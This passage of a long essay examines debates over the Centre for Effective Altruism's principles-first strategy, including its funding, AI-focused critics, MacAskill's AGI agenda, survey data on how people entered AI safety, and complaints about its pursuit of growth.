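Savoie asked organisations to say what they would do over the next 12 months, by activity and by cause. They did not have to justify their plans. He filled in a template for his own organisation, listing where its time and money went and which parts might surprise people. He praised the careers adviser 80,000 Hours for publishing similar information. Readers could work out from it that only about 20% of the organisation's effort went to areas outside existential risk and EA community-building, which he thought would surprise many people in EA.

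One reader had been sending people interested in public health to 80,000 Hours, and learning the figure made them nervous about doing so. This is a small example, but it shows the harm critics have in mind better than an imaginary medical centre can. Publishing the figure had not been enough, because this reader had been advising others without having seen it.

Not everybody wanted more disclosure. One commenter thought organisations courting wealthy donors have to sell themselves, which can conflict with being completely open. Another thought CEA already published enough, and that many people would never look however much it added. They quoted CEA's website, which referred readers to a March 2021 post for the limits of its work.

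In that post, *Things CEA is not doing*, CEA said it might help local groups with fellowships and workshops on particular causes but had no other plans for cause-specific work. By August 2024 it had supported two summits on existential security and held the Bay Area conference on catastrophic risks. CEA was entitled to change its plans, but anyone who relied on the 2021 statement would have been wrong about its cause-specific work, which was what critics cared about.

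CEA's chief of staff told Savoie's readers in 2023 that a website redesign was on hold until CEA had a new director and perhaps a new strategy. Robinson's post later supplied much of the missing information, including how each program treated different causes, why AI safety got the most attention and who provided most of the money. It did not include a chart of CEA's effort by cause, which Savoie had said would be very useful.

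### Whether CEA owes its position to the community

A misleading name is more serious if people gave CEA its position because of that name. Oliver Habryka, the EA Global founder who objected to Robinson's line about teams and customers, believed they had. He compared CEA's position with his own at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. He wants the site to improve people's reasoning and reduce existential risk, but its writers and commenters have put a great deal of work into it. He thought long-standing contributors would be justifiably angry if Lightcone banned them because it believed this would do the most good.

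Habryka also argued that the community gave CEA more than its donors did, because the work of all the people who plan their lives around EA is worth far more than CEA's grants. He estimated that a basic leadership organisation would need only a few hundred thousand dollars a year, which a small fraction of the community could easily provide.

Jason, the commenter who thought that anyone could put on a rival conference, therefore wanted to give CEA more freedom in running its own. He suggested that people may have come simply because CEA, with Open Philanthropy's money, put on a better conference than anyone else could. On this view, nobody gave CEA a mandate. He still thought that CEA should not keep the opportunity to itself, since large numbers of people in EA can gather in one city only two or three times a year. He expected it to cooperate with groups that hold their own events around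 EA Global, and to let attendees use the conference app to meet people who had come only for those events.

Jason said that Habryka's account of how CEA took over the annual gathering could change his mind. If it did, he said, CEA might have to state openly that EA Global was not a semi-official community event, and give others time to set up a replacement.

Robinson thought that if anyone could claim to be CEA's customers, it was the donors. Patrick Gruban, another commenter, similarly wrote that funders pay CEA to have an impact, and that CEA works with whichever members it expects will help it do that. Arepo replied that ordinary members also give money to CEA, so they would be customers by this definition too.

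In part of this argument, the two sides were addressing different questions. Robinson defended putting the world ahead of members' satisfaction, and mentioned that CEA had cut back on meals and snacks at its events. Jason answered that this made the critics sound self-interested. They also wanted to improve the world, and the disagreement was over whose judgement about how to do it should count: the donors', the staff's or the community's.

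If Habryka is right, CEA misuses other people's trust when it lets a funder's priorities set the agenda. Jason thinks CEA can legitimately emphasise AI at its own conferences if it is open about this and leaves room for others. But his view assumes that critics could put on a rival event, and anyone who wanted to match EA Global would probably have to ask the same funder for money.

### Disclosure and the search for other funders

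Robinson responded to worries about CEA's funder mainly by being open about them. Ulrik Horn, a commenter, loved that he had been upfront about a possible conflict between the funder's focus and CEA's. AGB, who had quoted the cardiology comparison, thought Robinson had covered the subject nicely. After August 2024, it is hard to argue that CEA was hiding the funder's influence from people who read the EA Forum closely. Students who meet EA through a local group or an introductory course are much less likely to have seen the post, and they are the people Jason most wanted to inform.

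The disclosure was also imprecise. A "majority" could be 55% or 95%, and CEA would have much more freedom to disagree with its funder in the first case. Jason's 80% was for the imaginary medical centre, not CEA. Arepo complained that the community did not know how CEA's funding broke down or how it weighed AI against other long-term causes. Robinson agreed that CEA should communicate more, and attributed the shortfall to a lack of time. Sarah Cheng, who worked on the EA Forum, said that a public comment could take her hours, and that she could not count any benefit from it in her estimates of impact because she had no way to value transparency.

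Robinson also wanted CEA to find a wider range of funders. In August 2024 he did not know whether Open Philanthropy would keep paying from one team's budget or spread the cost across several. Spreading the cost would loosen CEA's tie to catastrophic risks but leave CEA just as dependent on Open Philanthropy as a whole. Gruban saw a good case for finding other donors, but warned that they would need more evidence of what CEA achieves, and that gathering it would take time CEA could use for its programs.

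CEA's later merger with EA Funds connects it with more donors, but money donated for farmed animals does not pay for EA Global. To judge whether Jason's criticism still applies, people would need to know who paid for CEA's conferences, groups and forum in 2025 and 2026, including how much came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and from which of its teams.

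## The criticism that the strategy gives AI too little weight

Jason thought that CEA gave AI more weight than its name implied, but others in EA worry that it gives AI too little. Some think AI is now so urgent that EA's general ideas have served their purpose, and that people and money should go directly to AI. CEA's co-founder William MacAskill supports the principles-first approach but fears that people can use it as an excuse to stay with the causes they already know.

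These critics want different things from CEA. The view that EA's ideas have served their purpose would mean that CEA should become an AI organisation or let one take its place, while MacAskill's view would mean that it should keep its strategy but change what it teaches.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

In March 2025 the careers adviser 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had also covered many others. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explained that AGI by 2030 now looked plausible, much sooner than most of the organisation's staff would have predicted five years earlier. It added that governments had not yet settled the rules for AGI, so people still had a chance to influence them, and that few were trying.

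The change affected some teams more than others. Advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI. The job board could keep listing other jobs with little effort, though it would be more selective about them. But writers who spend a month on an article about malaria can't spend it on AI, so 80,000 Hours told readers not to expect new articles on topics unrelated to AGI. It kept its old articles online and went ahead with a general career guide that was nearly ready.

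80,000 Hours admitted that this would leave other causes more neglected. It would do little or no research into careers outside AI and less to build the EA community. It called the decision a bet, and said that not everyone who wants to do good should work on AI. It mentioned Animal Advocacy Careers, Probably Good and CEA as sources of other kinds of advice. The loss was considerable for EA as a whole, because 80,000 Hours had been one of the main ways people came into the community. About a quarter of the newest members who answered the community's 2024 survey had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours.

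Howie, CEA's chief of staff, responded on the EA Forum that CEA's approach "remains the same today". He agreed that AI risk was critically important and thought 80,000 Hours was applying EA's principles, which require people to update their plans when they learn something new. But he and Robinson still believed CEA could do the most good by increasing the number of people who act on those principles. He was sad that 80,000 Hours would no longer help so directly with that, and he saw openings for CEA to fill some of the gaps.

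Both organisations could be right. Robinson had argued for a mixed portfolio, and if the best mix stays the same, a large organisation's move from general outreach to AI makes the remaining general outreach more valuable. 80,000 Hours changed course because it thought the best mix had changed. If AGI arrives in 2030, a student who joins an EA group in 2025, spends a year comparing causes and then trains for three years will have about a year left to help. If it arrives in 2045, the year spent comparing causes is a small loss and may save her from a poor choice.

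One forum user, untanglerfish, therefore asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to its broader work if short timelines proved wrong, using criteria such as a level of AI investment or a test that models would have to pass by 2030. 80,000 Hours said it would look for signs that the strategy was failing, but it had not yet chosen any and would set a fairly high threshold for changing course. People who care about other causes have good reason to want a firmer commitment, because by 2030 most of the staff who know about those causes may have left.

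### Whether people will forget why they chose AI

One critic on the EA Forum saw the decision by 80,000 Hours as the clearest example of a wider trend, in which people who used to call themselves effective altruists now said simply that they worked on AI safety. The critic feared that people who treat AI safety as the goal would stop asking whether their own work does the most good, but didn't think everyone had to advertise a connection with EA, since doing so can make it harder to build alliances.

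This matters even to somebody who is sure that AI is the top priority, because "AI safety" covers very different projects. Researchers can say they work on AI safety whether they focus on petty scams that use chatbots or on preventing an AI takeover. The critic had met several people who seemed unaware that anyone worried about existential risk, even though they had taken a course from BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field. The critic blamed introductory material that covered discrimination, copyright and worker exploitation before any of the dangers that drew EA to the subject.

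Organisations can drift in a similar way. Suppose a think tank takes up respectable, low-stakes questions to win influence that it plans to use against existential risk later. It hires well-connected people who don't share the plan. The staff who cared most about existential risk dislike the change and leave. By the time the think tank has the influence, nobody there wants to use it as the founders intended.

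The critic proposed that people regularly compare their projects with the worst suffering they know of, such as factory farming or the deaths of children from preventable diseases, and explain why their own work matters more. Someone working to ease the regulatory burden on small software developers might find this hard. I expect the exercise would weed out some weak AI projects but persuade few people to leave AI.

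The evidence that people have already stopped thinking about priorities is weak. The critic described a retreat of about 25 people, held by a former EA group under a neutral name, where nearly all the sessions were about AI and only three or four people were vegetarian or vegan. In earlier years, the critic would have expected about 70% to be. But the critic fictionalised the account, and diet is a rough guide to whether someone still thinks about priorities.

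Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, replied that people and organisations have always needed some intermediate goal to aim at. A malaria charity, for example, aims to hand out nets without constantly revisiting what is good. But progress on AI risk is much harder to measure, so a group that aims at AGI can more easily fool itself. Koehler seems to take this danger seriously. She wanted her own team to keep teaching EA's ideas and sending people to the community, partly because work on AGI needs people who can make moral judgements in unfamiliar situations and resist being swayed by money and fashion.

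### MacAskill's third way

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025), MacAskill rejected two attitudes he had met among people in EA. He often heard one of them from people at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley where many people work on AI safety. They saw EA as a "legacy movement" that would wither, and they did not mind. They thought EA had given them a head start of about ten years in noticing AI, but that they no longer needed tools for finding the most important problem of their time because they had already found it.

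Others thought EA should go back to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. MacAskill had a vaguer impression of this view, from conversations and online discussion. He said he strongly agreed with principles-first EA, but worried that it could become cover for "same old cause-areas we always had".

He proposed that EA should take on the whole transition to a world with AGI as a major part of its mission. He thought that the problems AGI would raise beyond technical alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and biological risk were, taken together, at least as important as those two. His list included:

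- AI character, such as whether an AI system should simply follow instructions or have virtues of its own
- the welfare of AI systems, and what economic and political rights they should have
- AI-driven persuasion, and the use of AI to help people reason and cooperate better
- coups by people who control powerful AI, the preservation of democracy, and gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence without any sudden takeover
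- the governance of space
- s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale
- macrostrategy, or research on the big picture

MacAskill would keep global health, factory farming, AI safety and biological risk as EA causes. But he wanted perhaps 30% or more of EA's teaching material to cover causes beyond those four, and about half of EA's online debate to concern the transition to AGI. He suggested that 15% of people should work mainly on the newer causes for now, rising to 30% or more.

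He gave several reasons for thinking EA was the right movement for this. Few people work on these problems, whereas a technical AI safety researcher at some companies could start on about $1 million a year, including shares. The problems suit people who follow strange arguments carefully and change their minds. They would also give EA something new to talk about. He found the EA Forum "pretty underwhelming" and thought much of the movement's intellectual core had stopped taking part.

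MacAskill was in effect asking CEA to act on Robinson's argument about adaptability. He compared EA to Y Combinator, a start-up investor that will fund a company in any industry if it expects to make money. Such an investor can still put most of its money into one industry. MacAskill believed that about 90% of Y Combinator's recent companies were in AI, although the only source he could find put the figure at over half for one batch in 2024.

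The complaint about "cover" is hard to assess. David Reinstein, a commenter, didn't see why a focus on principles would tie anyone to existing causes, and asked for a prominent example because there was none in MacAskill's essay. If MacAskill meant that CEA neglects AI, he would be wrong, since AI safety was already getting more of its attention than any other cause. But his "same old" causes include AI safety, so an organisation could spend most of its time on AI and still ignore AI rights or coups. CEA had made at least one effort to go beyond those causes in 2024, when the EA Forum held its debate week on AI welfare.

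The dispute was also friendly. MacAskill thanked Robinson and Howie at the end of the essay. Toby Tremlett, who was planning the EA Forum's events for the next year, asked readers how the forum could encourage more discussion of these problems.

MacAskill's plan would address part of Jason's criticism. If EA openly made the transition to AGI part of its identity, newcomers would know what to expect, though they would find even less about malaria.

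### Objections to the new list

Nick Laing, who wrote the most popular reply, liked the plan but thought MacAskill had judged EA too much by its new ideas. He wrote that EA's charities and campaigns were doing well, and that GiveWell had raised a record $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. People who have spent years building skills in one field may also waste those skills if they keep moving to the next cause. MacAskill answered that EA exists to ask whether people are doing the most good, not just a lot of good. He expected more change in the next two decades than in the last two centuries, so he would be surprised if the old priorities stayed right throughout.

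Another commenter, cb, thought that the new problems were important but that newcomers would find it hard to do useful work on them, because there are few mentors and people get little feedback on whether their ideas are good. The commenter also suspected that people in EA overrate speculative, philosophical subjects because they enjoy them. MacAskill had already granted much of this. He expected most people to pursue other careers for the time being and switch when the new fields had more organisations and jobs.

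People who expect an AI takeover might object that nothing else matters until someone has prevented it. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, used simple arithmetic to show why this doesn't follow. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI takes over and, if it doesn't, a 90% chance that people squander most of the future's value anyway. The chance of a future close to the best possible is then 10% of 10%, or 1%. Eliminating either risk would raise it to 10%. Halving both risks would raise it to 55% of 55%, or about 30%, and would probably be easier.

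The result depends on the second number. MacAskill imagined somebody who accepts the 90% risk of takeover but thinks that other problems would destroy only half of the future's value. The future is then worth 5% of its potential on average. Eliminating the risk of takeover would raise that to 50%, while halving both that risk and the loss from other problems would raise it to only 41%. He still favoured working on both, since eliminating a risk is much harder than halving it.

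RobertM, a commenter who works at Lightcone, disagreed for another reason. He thought humans would almost certainly no longer be in charge once superintelligent AI exists, whether things go well or badly. Work to preserve democracy would then matter only if it made a friendly superintelligence more likely. This seems to me a more serious objection than the risk of takeover alone, because Ord assumes in his calculations that people can act on both problems in advance.

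In another of the most popular replies, Wei Dai worried that humanity cannot solve some of these problems without pausing AI for decades. For instance, people may have to understand consciousness before they can know how to treat AI systems. Dai feared that if EA builds a field around such problems, its members' jobs and status will depend on having promising solutions, and they will be slower to admit that the world needs a pause.

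MacAskill replied that shorter delays could do a lot of good. He assumed that each doubling of the time available adds about the same value, or that early doublings add more. On that view, extending a period of very rapid AI progress from six months to a year is worth at least as much as extending it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve.

Dai answered that this changes if people must solve several problems and failing at any one ruins the result. In his example, the chance of solving one problem is 50% with no pause, 75% after what can be read as ten years, and 87.5% after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. But if there are four such problems, the chance of solving them all is about 6%, 32% and 59%, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. Nobody knows how many problems there are or whether one failure would ruin everything. MacAskill's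 case for spreading people across the new causes is much stronger if partial success is worth having.

A commenter called Yarrow rejected the premise of the discussion and put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. Yarrow argued that language models mostly memorise, and doubted that AI agents would improve much over the next few years. Another commenter pointed out that the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, had risen from under 10% to 29% during 2025. Agents have since become far more capable, contrary to what Yarrow expected.

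The commenter zdgroff raised a milder objection about balance. He agreed that EA should discuss more than AI takeover, but thought that principles-first EA works best with a range of causes, because the range shows newcomers that people can share the principles and still disagree. He would worry if more than 50% or 60% of the discussion were about AI, a limit close to MacAskill's target of about 50% for online debate.

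### How people got into AI safety

Someone who cares only about AI should still support general EA outreach if it brings more or better people into AI safety than direct recruitment does. MacAskill thinks people from EA do better work in the field. He quoted Caleb Parikh, who named prominent figures such as Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris and Beth Barnes as people close to EA. But the argument can easily become circular, because people in EA will tend to name work that people in EA do when asked which AI safety work is best.

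The most useful data come from Open Philanthropy, which asked people in 2020 and again in 2023 what had shaped their careers. The 2023 survey covered 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies and policy organisations. They named their four most important influences without a list to choose from. Asya Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, published these results, among others:

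| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| EA Forum | 11 | 3% |
| MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors | 6 | 2% |
| An online introductory course on AGI safety | 5 | 2% |

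This result favors EA less clearly than it first appears to, because the people surveyed mostly described influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and few universities had an AI safety group. University groups were the most common answer, but that figure combines EA groups with AI safety groups, so it can't show which kind works better.

Bergal, who works on this kind of funding at Coefficient Giving, acknowledged other limits of the survey. Open Philanthropy found some respondents through organisations that recruit people into the field, and those respondents were more likely to credit such organisations. It also paid for many of the programs in question, and respondents may have had its grantees in mind when they answered. About 60% named at least one program or organisation that her team was funding.

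An older set of interviews supports the same conclusion. *How to become an AI safety researcher* reports that all the researchers interviewed knew of EA or of the rationality community around LessWrong, and that most were active in at least one. But when nearly everyone who worries about AI belongs to two small communities, nearly every researcher will come from them, whatever those communities do to recruit people.

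Bergal also collected career stories from nine people whose work she admired. Five had clearly come through EA. Nanda, for example, found EA online at 14, joined the EA group at Cambridge and nearly went into finance before a call with 80,000 Hours helped change his plans. The other four were closer to the direct route. One of them, Adam Kaufman, joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety club, met Shlegeris at one of its retreats and went to work for him at Redwood Research.

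Most of the stories don't fit clearly on one side. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety company Apollo Research, started with a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, which somebody gave him in his first week at university. He later got a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and said Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS. Ryan Kidd, who now runs MATS, ranked his university's EA group as his most important influence, followed by *The Precipice*, a workshop on AI risk and MATS itself. For people like Kidd, general and direct outreach were stages of the same route. Without CEA, MATS might have had fewer good applicants, and some people from EA groups might never have found a way into research if MATS hadn't existed.

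Bergal chose these people herself, and most of them got involved before 2023. She thinks more people used to come to AI safety through EA, and that more now find it directly. This is plausible, since the news now covers AI risk widely. Students in 2015 might have needed an EA group to learn that the field existed, but in 2026 they may only need someone to tell them how to apply.

Bergal's team funds both kinds of outreach. Its grantees include CEA as well as MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours, so a funder concerned mainly with AI evidently still sees some value in a general EA organisation. But nearly all the new projects she most wanted to see were specific to AI. One was a large event for newcomers, similar to EA Global but about AI risk. She would have less reason to want this event if she thought EA Global served the same purpose as well as an AI conference could.

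Quality is even harder to judge than numbers. Critics of recruitment worry that people who come for AI alone will end up making AI more powerful instead of safer. In the comments on Bergal's essay, a person from MATS reported that about eight times as many of its former participants worked in safety as in advancing AI capabilities. That is reassuring about direct training, but the ratio combines people who came through EA with everyone else. To test MacAskill's claim, MATS could ask applicants how they first got interested and check years later whether those who came through EA had done different work from the rest.

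Another commenter thought perhaps half of the people starting in AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. If so, the field will need fewer extra technical researchers and more people who can decide which questions the systems should work on. General EA outreach might be better at finding such people, though a good AI safety course could also teach its students to compare priorities.

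Self-reports cannot settle the matter, because people don't know what they would have done otherwise. Kaufman guessed that without Harvard's club he would have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do", but he might have found an online course a month later. Someone who credits her EA group may be right that it made the difference in 2019, when there were few alternatives, but her answer would still be a poor guide to what a new group would achieve today. Surveys of successful recruits also don't count the hours and money that each program spent, or the people who came to one meeting and never returned.

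### AI safety groups on campus

MacAskill wrote that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups at universities. He thought this was probably a mistake, at least to the extent it was happening, but admitted that he didn't know the details. The critic who wrote about the retreat also saw local and university groups converting to AI safety. Neither writer showed how common these changes were.

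The commenter cb recalled that in their last two years at university, the AI safety group was "way more exciting and serious and intellectually alive" than the EA group. The AI safety group's members thought more about the ideas between meetings and changed their career plans because of them, while the EA group attracted people who liked to talk. cb added that the people who ran the AI safety group, at least at first, had EA values themselves but chose not to put their energy into the EA group.

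This suggests one way displacement could happen without anybody closing an EA group. A university has only a few students able and willing to run a society. If the best of them start an AI safety group, the EA group gets weaker organisers, its meetings get duller, and the next year's ambitious students go elsewhere. But cb described a single university, and the AI safety group there may have attracted people who would never have joined an EA group.

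MacAskill's main argument for keeping EA groups was about timing. If a typical member is 20 and needs three years before she can contribute much to AI safety, a student recruited in 2025 would start to help in 2028, and would have little time if AGI came soon after. Many of the other problems he raised, such as how to treat AI systems, will still need work after AGI arrives, and they matter most if it comes slowly. But a commenter on Bergal's essay put the delay at less than a year for many recruits, including some university students. If so, campus AI safety groups can be useful even on short timelines, and MacAskill's argument is much weaker.

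He also took seriously the opposing argument that interest in AI is booming and an AI safety group can use that interest in ways an EA group can't. His best guess was that universities should have both kinds of group where possible, with shared events on the transition to AGI. That is sensible at Harvard or Oxford, but a small university may have enough organisers for only one.

CEA still supports EA groups at universities, and Coefficient Giving funds both EA and AI safety groups. Together they could learn more about the groups' effects than anyone has by asking people to recall what influenced them. They could choose similar universities that have neither kind of group and randomly assign each one to get help starting either an EA group or an AI safety group. Three years later, they could compare how many students from each university had gone into AI safety, how good their work was, and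 how much the groups had cost.

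## The criticism that CEA pursues growth more than principles

Some critics support the principles-first policy but complain that CEA doesn't follow it. Harri Besceli made this case at greatest length in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, published in May 2026. He had worked on CEA's groups team from 2016 to 2021 and was later a fund manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund until March 2026. He supported principles-first stewardship, but he thought CEA's focus on growth was helping to make EA more ideological and less interested in the truth.

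### Growth as the cornerstone

CEA deliberately put growth aside in 2024 while it hired staff and cut costs. Its March 2025 strategy reversed that decision. Robinson and Howie called growth the "cornerstone" of EA's momentum and "Community Building 101", and gave two reasons for pursuing it. The first was that people who act on EA's principles do good through their careers and donations, so more of them would do more good. The second was that growth would show funders, organisers and the wider world that EA had recovered from FTX and was worth listening to.

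Besceli rejected the second reason. He hoped people would listen to EA because it had true and valuable things to say, and thought that if funders cared more about its size, CEA was trying to impress the wrong people. Recent history supports him. Robinson and Howie themselves attributed EA's rapid growth after 2021 to FTX's money and Bankman-Fried's fame, so anyone who took that growth as a sign of health would have been wrong. Besceli accepted the first reason only if newcomers actually applied the principles, and he suspected that many were just following a recruitment path.

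He also thought CEA had borrowed its focus on growth from start-ups, since few of the other communities he knew tried hard to grow. Nobody can count the good that EA does the way a start-up counts its revenue, so CEA counts other things, such as career changes. If staff work to raise the number of career changes, it can go up without them doing any more good.

Chris Leong, a forum user familiar with EA in Australia, had pointed out a "deep tension" when the strategy first appeared. He wrote that fewer people care about EA's principles than about one of its causes, and that a community can teach its principles more thoroughly if it grows slowly. Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's growth work, replied that many people would agree with the principles but had never heard of EA. She cited a study at New York University which suggested that students who sympathised with EA outnumbered those who also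 knew about it by more than five to one. Her reply answers Leong's point about numbers but not his point about teaching, because a group can't teach 200 students as carefully as 20.

Another commenter made the opposite complaint, that CEA had spent years holding growth back. They were surprised to read that growth had "long been at the core" of CEA's mission.

### How a funnel can decide the answer

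CEA tracks people through an engagement funnel. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) classes someone who clicks a link in CEA's newsletter as exploring EA, someone who attends a regional EAGx conference as actively involved, and someone with a high-impact job as "actualizing impact". Besceli objected that "How can I do the most good?" is not an open question if the people who design the funnel already know roughly where they want everyone to end up.

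His best evidence came from his own work. From 2018 to 2021 he managed Community Building Grants, a CEA program that pays people to organise local groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2018) reported that it had offered 22 grants, worth $623,000. It would judge the grants in the first year mainly by how many group members applied for internships or graduate programs in priority areas and reached an interview, and after that by how many went to work in those areas.

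CEA based its list of suitable roles on the careers that 80,000 Hours ranked highest, but made it somewhat broader. A commenter objected that members who moved into global poverty or animal welfare might not count. CEA replied that it expected to count anyone working at an organisation on 80,000 Hours' job board, which covered both causes.

Besceli now thinks that judging grants mainly by careers was a mistake. Organisers often gave members career advice, and their own funding depended partly on what those members did next. Jason proposed a rule against judging organisers by their members' causes to prevent this kind of pressure. Organisers also had few other sources of help. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Update on CEA's group support and EA Community Building Grants* (2019), the two other organisations that had supported EA groups had moved away from helping organisers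 directly.

CEA recognised this danger from the start, warning in 2018 that organisers might push people towards jobs that didn't suit them, or stop asking whether those jobs were best. It hoped to limit the harm by giving credit for other achievements. Besceli told forum users at the time that CEA also looked at donation pledges, group projects and signs of a sustainable community.

The incentive is therefore well documented, but its effects are not. Besceli found them difficult to judge and described no case in which an organiser had given bad advice. An organiser from EA Lund, in Sweden, replied that the group had never focused narrowly on careers, whatever CEA might have preferred to fund. The organiser added that people who run groups tend to be unusually principled. This may be true, but an organiser's own view is weak evidence for it.

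Besceli didn't know whether funders still judged groups this way, but CEA still counts careers. Li and colleagues used LinkedIn data to find recent participants in CEA's programs who held high-impact jobs, and planned to focus CEA's growth work on increasing the number of people who contribute on that scale. But this count is for CEA as a whole, so it puts less pressure on an individual organiser than a decision about her own grant would.

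### Outreach that is really for AI safety

Besceli suspected that many people want EA to grow because they think its recommended causes, especially AI safety, need more workers. He thought recruiting for those causes directly would be more honest. Otherwise, a student may mistake encouragement to work on AI for impartial advice. Jason had asked CEA to be open about its funder's influence, and Besceli was asking for similar openness about organisers' motives, which are much harder for an outsider to check.

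Tristan Katz, who wrote one of the most popular replies, saw no problem with steering people towards AI safety. He said a science teacher can explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet, encourage students to become climate scientists and still teach them to question what they hear. Another commenter asked whether people in EA should be as confident in their answers as a science teacher is about how cells work. Katz said no, and suggested that economics or conservation biology was a closer comparison.

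Even that comparison has limits, because the case for putting existential risk first relies partly on ethics. The Lund organiser, who agreed with Besceli that EA sometimes fell short in seeking the truth, gave an example from 80,000 Hours' new book. The book presents preventing the end of civilisation as a strong candidate for the best way to help future generations, because such a catastrophe would stop them from existing. This assumes that it is good to bring more happy people into existence, and many people in EA are unsure of that. An organiser who treats that question as settled strongly influences which cause a student chooses, even if he never mentions a job.

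### Who drifts away

Besceli also worried about people who hold EA's principles but doubt its usual conclusions. A doctor, for example, might care about strangers everywhere and readily change her mind, but distrust numerical estimates and be unconvinced by the case for AI safety. Others would see her as less "aligned" with EA. She would be a weaker candidate for EA jobs, feel less at home and eventually stop coming. The people who remained would agree with one another more, so the next doubter would feel even more out of place. Besceli thought growth would speed this up, because CEA can more easily attract people who already agree with the usual conclusions.

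He believed the process had gone far enough that EA was "in fact dying" as a community and an intellectual project. This claim is the least well-supported part of his essay. He cited a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70% of respondents called EA an ideology, but anyone who saw the poll could answer it. He also wrote that none of the long-standing members he knew belonged to a local group and that only a handful were active on the EA Forum.

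Other long-standing members explained their absence differently. Koehler thought such members still worked on important problems, donated and debated with one another, but did less of it on the forum or in local groups. She added that shorter AI timelines leave less time for open-ended discussion, and thought it reasonable to act sooner. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research said he avoided the forum because he found it full of "dumb criticisms", not because he disliked EA. Ryan Carey, however, agreed with Besceli that EA no longer felt intellectually lively, though he put this down partly to the professionalisation of EA and AI safety.

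The community's 2024 survey gives each side some support. James Herbert, who works at EA Netherlands, pointed out that overall satisfaction had stayed stable and that older members rated their chances of staying as highly as newer members did. But older members were less satisfied. CEA adopted its growth strategy too late for the survey to show whether it had made any difference.

### What Besceli would do instead

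Besceli would start by finding out whether people and organisations in EA apply its principles. He would judge CEA by how well the community reasons and argues, and put less weight on attendance. He would have CEA first create something that experienced, thoughtful members want to be part of, and then expand from there. He would also have it seek out people who share the principles but start from different assumptions, hold more contests for criticism of EA, and inform the public about EA's faults as well as its successes.

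He also thought that people had lost trust in EA after FTX partly for good reason, so CEA should make the community more trustworthy before trying to improve its reputation. Neel Nanda had made a similar point in March 2025, arguing for better governance and more openness about what went wrong. McCurdy cited a published review of lessons from Effective Ventures as one such effort, but didn't claim it was enough.

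It is hard to know whether this plan has worked. While at the Infrastructure Fund, Besceli wrote in *Brief updates on EAIF* that he wanted a much better understanding of what it would mean for EA to thrive. Gemma, a volunteer organiser in London, suggested some measures in a comment on his 2026 essay, including how confidently members can explain their reasoning to friends and family outside EA. CEA could test this fairly cheaply, and someone who had only followed a recruitment path would probably do badly.

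A commenter called Kestrel proposed that members fund their own local groups. The groups would pay administrators while volunteers set the direction, as Quakers do. Organisers would then have less reason to please CEA, though they might neglect newcomers in favour of paying members. Another commenter, Kirsten, had promoted member funding in London but could never persuade the organisers, who saw no reason to give up guaranteed salaries from foundations.

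### What the name ought to imply

Soon after Robinson's August 2024 post, Leong worked out what he thought a principles-first policy should mean in practice:

- CEA would worry less about fast growth and look for people who can discuss what the principles imply.
- Local groups would plan more events that long-standing members want to attend.
- CEA would move some resources from outreach to mentoring, training and better reasoning.
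- The community would tolerate more weirdness and worry less about jargon.
- The EA Forum would hold more debates about causes.

Groups devoted to a single cause could still pursue rapid growth. Leong also thought that EA's bad press and tighter funding had made rapid growth less attractive.

CEA then made growth central to its next strategy. Although Leong was well informed and sympathetic, the name had led him to expect something quite different. This supports Arepo's complaint that the principles give no meaningful indication of how CEA will behave. Scope sensitivity can justify fast growth, because more people can do more good, while scout mindset can justify slow growth, because hurried recruits may not learn to think for themselves. One of CEA's defenders replied that other material explains the principles in detail and that having a clear direction was already an improvement.

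Another forum user proposed a stronger principle, that CEA should compare different kinds of benefit on a single scale. For example, CEA might have to say how many families' incomes a donor would need to double to do as much good as saving one child's life. Its choices between causes would then be much easier to predict.

Another critic thought "principles-first" was only a new name for cause neutrality, since Robinson's examples were things CEA already did. This critic expected a principles-first policy to reward people who uphold the principles and hold others to account for breaking them. The critic also thought FTX had shown why integrity and incentives belonged on the list of principles. Robinson left integrity out because many other communities claim it. That makes sense if the list is meant to show what sets EA apart, but not if it is meant to guide people's behaviour. Besceli's account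 of the grants shows why incentives matter too, because an organiser can hold all four principles and still have a financial reason to favour one career.

### CEA's replies

Robinson and Howie had said from the start that they did not want "growth at all costs". Their other goals were to improve EA's reputation, find more funders and strengthen CEA itself. They recognised that growth could attract bad actors, weaken the community's culture and reasoning, or give newcomers a bad experience. McCurdy told organisers that the strategy should not change their plans much. She advised them to keep advertising widely at the start of term and then concentrate on the people who took the ideas most seriously. She later admitted that CEA might give growth too much attention because it was better prepared for that than for its other goals.

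Li and colleagues described internal rules that put real-world impact ahead of targets. In one case, CEA held off promoting its listing of EA opportunities because it wasn't sure the service was ready. So CEA has turned down some easy growth, but Besceli was more worried about whether people think for themselves. Under another rule, staff are responsible for moving people from one program to the next, which is close to what he objects to.

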